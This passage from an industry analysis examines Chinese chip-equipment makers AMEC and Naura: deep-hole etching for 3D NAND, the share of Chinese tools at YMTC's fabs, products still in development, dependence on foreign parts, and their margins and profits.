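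The depth of these holes is the main difficulty. At an aspect ratio of 60:1, a hole 100 nm wide is 6 micrometres deep, and at 90:1 it is 9 micrometres deep. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* (2026) puts the thickness of today's stacks at 7 to 10 micrometres, so cutting 100 nm holes through them in a single etch would require a ratio of 70:1 to 100:1. A fab with a 60:1 tool can build the stack in two or more sections and etch each one separately, but this adds steps, and the holes have to line up.

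Deeper holes are harder to etch because fewer ions and reactive fragments reach the bottom, and the waste gas has further to travel out. Ions that arrive at a slight angle hit the walls, so the hole can bulge or bend. The mask on top also wears away during etching.

AMEC's tool for this job is the Primo UD-RIE, a CCP etcher. The company says customers began using it in volume production for deep holes in 2024 and for deep trenches in 2025, and it calls its 60:1 etcher standard equipment in China. AMEC had installed nearly 200 UD-RIE stations by mid-2025, according to *业绩持续高速成长，逐步建立半导体设备平台* (邹, 2025), a note from the brokerage Central China Securities. That was about 4% of its more than 4,500 CCP stations by then, so most of AMEC's machines do less demanding work. AMEC's smaller ICP base has been growing faster, from over 1,200 stations in mid-2025 to 1,800 at the end of the year.

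AMEC has completed laboratory work on a successor to the UD-RIE that etches at very low temperatures, and 姚 and 胡 expect it to reach an aspect ratio of 90:1. AMEC says another low-temperature machine, the ICP etcher Nanova LUX-Cryo, has passed a customer's tests, won repeat orders and entered volume production on the customer's line for next-generation chips.

Filling the holes is also difficult, because tungsten leaves a void if it closes the top of a hole before the bottom is full. For the word lines, the gas has to travel down a trench and then sideways between the oxide layers, depositing metal evenly all the way. AMEC sells three tungsten tools, one for ordinary CVD, one for holes with a high aspect ratio and one for ALD, and says they cover every use of tungsten in memory chips. It had shipped more than 300 film deposition stations by the end of 2025. TrendForce's *China Memory Expansion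 Lifts Domestic Equipment Suppliers* (2026) also reports that leading Chinese memory makers have validated AMEC's tungsten CVD tools and placed batch orders. But TrendForce relies on a Chinese news outlet whose wording closely follows AMEC's annual report, so this is probably not independent confirmation.

The best figure for a Chinese film tool at YMTC is Piotech's. The Shenyang company raised its share of YMTC's plasma-enhanced CVD machines from 15% to 30%, according to TrendForce, again citing Jiemian. Fabs use this type of CVD to deposit the alternating films of the stack.

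Naura's role at YMTC is less clear. 3DTested's *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions* lists Naura as a supplier of etch and CVD tools to YMTC. Tom's Hardware reports that Naura supplies etch tools for chips with more than 300 layers, and YMTC is the obvious Chinese customer for these. Naura's tools may not cut the deepest holes, because a flash chip also needs many easier etch steps. Naura does sell a CCP etcher for insulating films, the Accura LX, but TrendForce's praise for it comes from a column on the question-and-answer site Zhihu.

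A source told the South China Morning Post, in *Tech war*, that YMTC had placed big orders with Naura for a project intended to use only Chinese equipment. YMTC had also asked its suppliers to remove logos and other identifying marks from their machines to reduce the suppliers' risk of US sanctions. Other sources told the newspaper that YMTC was working with a major Beijing company on replacement parts for its Lam Research machines, including wafer chucks. Naura fits that description, and Reuters' sources have separately linked it to such chucks.

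### How much of YMTC's equipment is Chinese

YMTC bought more than 80% of its equipment from the United States and Japan before the controls, its supply-chain chief, Zheng Jiuli, said in the South China Morning Post's *China's top memory chip maker can't wean itself off US for now*. Morgan Stanley later estimated the Chinese share of YMTC's equipment at 45%, far higher than at other large Chinese fabs, 3DTested reports.

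People familiar with YMTC's plans told Reuters in April 2026 that more than half the equipment in the company's third Wuhan fab was Chinese, including critical tools for stacking the layers. They also said that YMTC had worked more closely with AMEC since the United States put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022. Neither company answered Reuters' questions. A share above 50% would be well above the highest estimate of the national average, the industry association's 35%, but the sources did not say whether they measured the share by number of machines or by spending.

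YMTC's fourth fab should have a still higher share. The company wants at least 60%, and possibly 70%, of the fab's equipment to be Chinese, according to *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026), a Brazilian article based on Reuters' reporting. *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026) also gives the 70% figure. The fab is meant to make chips with more than 300 layers. YMTC still depends on foreign suppliers for lithography and inspection machines.

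That dependence casts doubt on the boldest claim about YMTC. In October 2025, the trade publication DigiTimes reported that the company had launched a pilot line with only Chinese tools and that the wider project aimed for 100% Chinese equipment, according to a copy of the report in the forum discussion *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. Six months later, Reuters' sources said that just over half of the third fab's equipment was Chinese. YMTC may well have such a pilot line, since a trial, unlike volume production, can run slowly and waste many wafers.

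Yield is the main unknown. *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (TechNode, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that YMTC's newest chips had more defects and lower yields when it made them with Chinese equipment. YMTC's share of China's flash market has since risen, from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Omdia. But those chips came from its first two fabs, which have many more foreign tools than the third. The third fab, due to start production in late 2026, will be a better test of yields with Chinese equipment.

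### What the expansion means for orders

YMTC's first two fabs can together process 200,000 wafers a month. Reuters' sources expect the third to reach 50,000 a month in 2027 and eventually 100,000, and YMTC plans two more fabs of the same size. The new fabs will also make some DRAM. Tom's Hardware reports that YMTC has set aside half of the third fab for it, while Reuters' sources said the split would depend on YMTC's progress in developing DRAM. DRAM needs a different mix of etch and deposition tools than NAND, so AMEC can't count on selling deep-hole etchers for all the new capacity.

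YMTC was already installing equipment in the third fab in April 2026, so it had placed orders for that fab. As of early November, it had not done so for the fourth, where construction is due to begin only in 2027. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) nevertheless describes the expansions at YMTC and CXMT as a turning point for toolmakers, with significant demand for etch and deposition equipment.

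The companies' sales did not yet show a surge. *China's chip equipment rally faces earnings test* (Liu, 2026) reported in July that investors were still waiting for proof that the memory boom was producing firm orders. Combined revenue at 14 large Chinese toolmakers had grown 32% in the first quarter, slightly less than the 35% in 2025. AMEC's growth then slowed to 17% in the third quarter and Naura's to 1%. Revenue lags orders, though, because a toolmaker may have to build, ship and install a machine before it can book the sale. The companies could therefore have orders for the third fab that do not yet appear in their revenue.

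## The remaining gaps in technology, parts and profit

Naura and AMEC can win orders from the new fabs only for the steps their tools can perform. AMEC's 2025 annual report lists 15 development projects, with a combined budget of 4.97 billion yuan, that show where its product range is still incomplete.

### Tools still in development

Seven of the projects stood as follows at the end of 2025:

| AMEC project | Use | Stage | Spent so far, of budget (billion yuan) |
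|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon-germanium epitaxy | Crystal films in transistors | Volume-production trials at 28 and 22 nm, customer trials at 7 nm and below | 0.40 of 0.45 |
| Plasma-enhanced CVD of titanium | Layer under tungsten contacts | Customer trials | 0.16 of 0.23 |
| Bottom-up tungsten CVD | Very small contacts | Passed a memory maker's sample tests | 0.08 of 0.34 |
| Copper PVD | Barrier and seed layers for wiring | Passed basic process and sample tests | 0.10 of 0.17 |
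| Combined PVD, CVD and ALD system | The same layers, below 10 nm | Passed basic process and sample tests | 0.15 of 0.47 |
| ALD of metal oxides | Protective films on side walls | Preliminary process tests | 0.06 of 0.18 |
| Silicon carbide epitaxy | Power chips | Customer trials | 0.12 of 0.13 |

Silicon-germanium at both ends of a transistor squeezes the silicon in between, which lets current flow faster. AMEC says some advanced steps for this tool have also reached volume-production trials.

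AMEC's copper tools are further from production. Before filling a trench with copper, a fab must deposit a barrier film and a thin copper seed layer for the rest to grow on. AMEC has so far made these films only on samples, which can't show whether a machine will run reliably for months. If customer trials began in early 2026 and took the usual 18 to 24 months, the tools would qualify in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. Naura is well ahead in these tools, since PVD is one of its main businesses.

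AMEC's ratings of its own technology are a poor guide to readiness, because it rates all 15 projects as internationally advanced, even the metal-oxide tool that has had only preliminary tests. The ICP etchers in the project "for 5–3 nm" logic are already baseline tools for some steps on customers' lines, but AMEC's stated goal for 3 nm is only to build and evaluate an alpha prototype. No Chinese fab is known to make 3 nm chips in volume, so the steps already in production are probably for less advanced chips.

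Naura's sales are better evidence of its tools' readiness than its own descriptions. In its 2024 annual report, Naura called many of its products' specifications internationally first-class, without saying in that passage which ones. Lin and colleagues at Bernstein estimate that Naura took 27% of Chinese vendors' sales of doping equipment in 2025, the first year in which it booked revenue from ion implanters. Naura also launched two hybrid bonding tools for 12-inch wafers in March 2026, according to 郭, 吕 and 王 (2026) in the Huatai research note *短期利润承压不改中长期平台化优势*, but a launch doesn't mean that a fab has qualified the tools.

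### How close the tools come to foreign ones

In August 2026, AMEC said that several of its new machines had reached advanced international levels on key measures and that some specifications beat those of standard foreign equipment. In its annual report, however, it acknowledged that Chinese equipment still trails foreign equipment in range, performance and large-scale production. Both statements can be true, because the August claim covers only selected specifications of some AMEC machines, not the whole Chinese industry.

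AMEC's most striking specification is for the Primo Twin-Star, an ICP tool that etches two wafers side by side. At best, the etch rates at its two stations differ by 0.02 nm a minute, about a tenth of the diameter of a silicon atom. AMEC also says that its ALD tungsten films vary in thickness by less than 1% from wafer to wafer. These figures suggest good control, but they don't show how often the machines break down or how many working chips they produce. AMEC says it is improving the running time of its installed tools, but gives no figure that a fab could compare with those of Lam Research, Applied Materials or Tokyo Electron.

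In low-temperature etching for the deepest memory holes, the clearest difference between AMEC and Lam is experience. Lam announced the third generation of its cryogenic etch technology in 2024, while AMEC finished laboratory work on its low-temperature CCP etcher in 2025. AMEC says the machine etches much more efficiently and uses far less fluorocarbon gas than its predecessor, but this doesn't show how it compares with Lam's tools.

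TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) reports that leading Chinese toolmakers have early tools capable of 7 nm production. It identifies the lack of a deep feedback loop with fabs as the main obstacle to qualifying these tools on yield. Some faults appear only after many wafers have passed through hundreds of other steps, so a toolmaker needs a fab to share its defect data and try each correction. Lam, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron can work this way with the world's most advanced chipmakers. Applied Materials (2026), for example, reports 11 research partnerships at its EPIC Center with leading chipmakers, universities and others.

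AMEC's baseline tools show that it already gets some of this feedback in China, and the new fabs there should provide more. But fabs that can't buy the newest scanners can give it only limited experience with the most advanced chips. A Chinese toolmaker may therefore catch up with foreign rivals on today's Chinese production lines while those rivals are already developing tools for the next generation of chips elsewhere.

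Bernstein's analysts are more optimistic. They say AMEC is widely seen as having the best technology among Chinese toolmakers and that Naura has the broadest product range, and they expect both to keep gaining share. That forecast depends partly on Chinese fabs' expansion plans and preference for local suppliers, so it could come true even if the tools don't match the best foreign ones.

Applied Materials is a natural benchmark for Naura because both sell many kinds of tools. TechInsights' *China Analysis* compares the two and calls Naura China's first integrated platform for wafer fab equipment. TechInsights expects Chinese toolmakers to make more acquisitions and sell their machines in bundles. A supplier with several tools on a line can adjust them to work together, but a fab that qualifies each step separately still has reason to reject a weak machine in the bundle.

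### Dependence on foreign parts and tools

Even a tool designed in China may need foreign parts. A plasma etcher contains radio-frequency power supplies, gas valves, and ceramic parts that must withstand the plasma without shedding particles. Substitutes for these parts must perform almost identically from one machine to the next, or the fab will have to adjust its recipe for each chamber.

Materials accounted for 89% of AMEC's production costs in 2025. AMEC buys from more than 800 suppliers worldwide. The five largest received 27% of its purchasing budget, including about 10% that went to the largest. It says it uses several suppliers for key parts and is buying more from Chinese companies, but it doesn't name its main suppliers or say how much of its spending goes abroad.

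AMEC spreads its spending across suppliers, which reduces the risk from losing any one of them, but this doesn't show how much AMEC depends on foreign parts. Lacking one cheap valve can stop a machine from shipping if no other valve meets the specification. US controls cover American parts for Chinese chipmaking tools, and Naura faces stricter treatment because it is on the Entity List. The MATCH Act could extend similar restrictions to parts from allied countries.

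It is unclear whether export controls caused the shortage of materials that Naura blamed for pressure on its deliveries in the third quarter of 2026. AMEC lists limited supplier capacity and trade restrictions as separate risks, and a boom in chipmaking can cause shortages without any new restrictions.

Naura's inventory was worth 28.6 billion yuan at the end of 2025, about 1.2 times its cost of sales for the whole year. The parts in it could keep production going if a supplier stopped shipping. But the total probably also includes unfinished machines and tools awaiting customers' approval, so it doesn't show how long Naura could manage without foreign parts.

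The fabs' dependence on foreign lithography and metrology also limits demand for Naura's and AMEC's tools, because a fab that can't get enough scanners or inspection machines has less reason to buy etchers. According to Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026), Chinese companies supplied less than 5% of China's lithography equipment in 2025 and about 12% of its metrology and inspection equipment. Bernstein puts the metrology and inspection share at 10%. Yole also warns that outsiders know much less than insiders about the true state of China's chip industry, which is a reason to treat such estimates with caution.

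Chinese fabs can still buy many American machines. Direct shipments from the United States to China fell by more than 34% to $2 billion in 2025, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs import record volumes of US chipmaking equipment*. But imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. The totals don't show which tools need a licence, so the change in route isn't by itself evidence of evasion.

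### Few customers abroad

AMEC says it has sold CCP etchers for foreign 3 nm lines, which is its best evidence that its tools can compete where buyers don't favor Chinese suppliers. It also says it has sold tools in volume to more advanced lines abroad. But its revenue from outside mainland China is shrinking. In 2025 it fell 32% in Taiwan, to 215 million yuan, and 22% in other markets, to 111 million. Together these markets made up 2.6% of AMEC's revenue, down from about 5% in 2024.

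Politics may explain part of the decline. Nikkei Asia reported in August 2025 that TSMC was removing Chinese tools from its 2 nm production lines because of possible US restrictions. If the report is right, AMEC's statement about more advanced lines may refer to earlier sales or to another customer. AMEC would also lose a demanding customer whose feedback could help it improve, even if TSMC removed the tools for political rather than technical reasons.

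TrendForce expects restrictions linked to the CHIPS Act (the US chip subsidy law) and purchasing bans by major fabs to limit Chinese toolmakers' long-term market. It also notes that global contract chipmakers keep their equipment consistent across plants. Restrictions on a US plant can therefore lead such a company to reject Chinese tools elsewhere too.

Yin's goal of putting AMEC in the industry's global first tier by 2035 will be hard to reach through sales in China alone. The Chinese market can support large companies, but sales there don't prove that foreign fabs would choose the same machines. AMEC's few foreign sales are some evidence that foreign fabs would buy them.

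### Growing sales, uneven profits

Naura's revenue rose by almost a third in 2025, but its profit fell. AMEC's profit has grown quickly, though much of the increase comes from investments rather than machine sales.

| | Naura, 2025 | AMEC, 2025 | Naura, first half of 2026 | AMEC, first half of 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 30.9% | 36.6% | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Net profit, billion yuan | 5.52 | 2.11 | 3.37 | 2.7–2.9 |
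| Change on a year earlier | −1.8% | +30.7% | +5.1% | +282% to +311% |
| Profit without one-off items, billion yuan | 5.34 | 1.55 | 3.34 | 1.0–1.2 |

Rising costs offset the gain from Naura's higher sales in 2025. Gross profit (revenue minus the cost of making the products) grew by about 3.0 billion yuan, but research costs recorded as expenses grew by about 1.7 billion, and selling and administrative costs by about 1.9 billion. Gross margin (gross profit as a share of revenue) fell from 42.9% to 40.1%. If it had stayed at 42.9%, Naura would have made almost 1.1 billion yuan more before tax, probably enough for profit to rise.

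The Huatai analysts attribute the lower margin to new machines still in customer trials and to the cost of upgrading their parts. A toolmaker may have to replace parts repeatedly before a fab approves a machine, and early versions cost more to build. The analysts also note that Naura increased its research staff by 42% and spent 274 million yuan more on employee share awards.

This explanation is plausible, but the pressure may last. Naura's gross margin fell in every quarter of 2025, from 43.0% in the first to 37.2% in the last. The same analysts forecast a margin of only about 40.6% in each year from 2026 to 2028, even though they recommend the shares and Huatai and its affiliates own at least 1% of Naura. *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth* (Li, 2026) reports still weaker gross margins and higher research spending in the first half of 2026. Naura's October report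 was more encouraging, with third-quarter profit up 5% on almost unchanged revenue.

Growth also ties up money. Naura's long-term loans more than tripled in 2025, from 3.9 billion to 13.0 billion yuan, in a year when it also paid for its stake in Kingsemi. Customers' advance payments fell from 6.2 billion to 4.3 billion yuan. Naura may have had fewer unfilled orders, or customers may have agreed to pay less upfront. The second explanation is more likely because the company says orders are growing, but these figures don't confirm it.

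AMEC expected equity investments to contribute about 1.98 billion yuan to its profit in the first half of 2026, compared with 0.17 billion a year earlier. Most of this depends on the valuations of its holdings, which can fall. Excluding one-off items, AMEC still expected profit to grow by 86% to 123%, a large improvement in its main business.

Part of that improvement depends on how AMEC accounts for research. It spent 2.04 billion yuan on research in those six months, 0.55 billion more than a year earlier, but its reported research expense rose by only 0.19 billion because AMEC records part of its development spending as an asset and charges it to later years. If it had charged the whole increase immediately, its profit excluding one-off items might have grown only about half as much. Chinese accounting rules allow this treatment, but it makes AMEC's profit harder to compare with those of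 American companies, which generally charge research costs immediately.

### Prices, research and consolidation

AMEC is more direct about why its own gross margin fell from 41.1% to 39.2% in 2025, saying it gave some customers discounts as its customer mix changed. Its two largest customers accounted for 59% of revenue, so they have considerable power to demand lower prices even without a price war.

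Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese toolmakers' margins appeared to be shrinking because the companies were undercutting one another to win orders that once went to foreign companies. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found a similar pattern in the accounts of ten listed companies. Nine increased revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but most didn't improve their gross margins. The two largest profit increases depended heavily on items other than equipment sales.

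Competition and new products both reduce gross margins, and the companies' accounts don't separate the two effects. AMEC's discounts support Shi's explanation, competition, though AMEC doesn't say whether a Chinese competitor forced it to offer them. Its research spending suggests that new products also played a part. Materials and low-value supplies made up 0.66 billion yuan of the 1.06 billion yuan increase in research expense in 2025, as one would expect of a company building many test machines.

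Both companies still earn lower margins than their largest American competitor. Applied Materials reported a gross margin of 50.3% for the quarter ending in July 2026. Its revenue that quarter was $9.12 billion, more than the combined revenue of Naura and AMEC for all of 2025, so it can spread its development costs over many more machines.

AMEC spends a larger share of its revenue on research than American toolmakers do, but much less money. In 2025 it spent 3.74 billion yuan (roughly $0.5 billion), or 30% of revenue. Naura expensed 5.44 billion yuan (about $0.8 billion) in research costs. Applied Materials' operating costs, which cover research, sales and administration, were about $1.5 billion in the July quarter. Even if only half of that was research, Applied spent about as much in three months as Naura expensed in a year.

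Research on chipmaking tools in China is also split among many companies. Wang Zhiyue, secretary-general of China's association of electronic production equipment makers, says that for many types of tool, more than 10 or even 20 Chinese companies are developing similar products. In Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026), Wang describes price wars and a scramble for supplies, and says the top three companies in each category could pull ahead of the rest. Wang expects the industry to take three to five years to get through this period.

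The crowding is worst in packaging and testing equipment. Fewer companies compete in wafer fab tools because these take more money and time to develop, so Naura and AMEC are less exposed than many smaller companies. Both are also large enough to buy competitors or companies that make tools they lack. Yin told Yicai that consolidation was inevitable, which fits AMEC's plans.

Fewer companies could mean less duplicated research and less pressure to cut prices. Naura and AMEC would still compete in etch, where they have almost equal sales and are moving into each other's specialities. Their customers, the chip fabs, might resist too much consolidation, because a second Chinese supplier gives them an alternative when a machine fails or a price rises.
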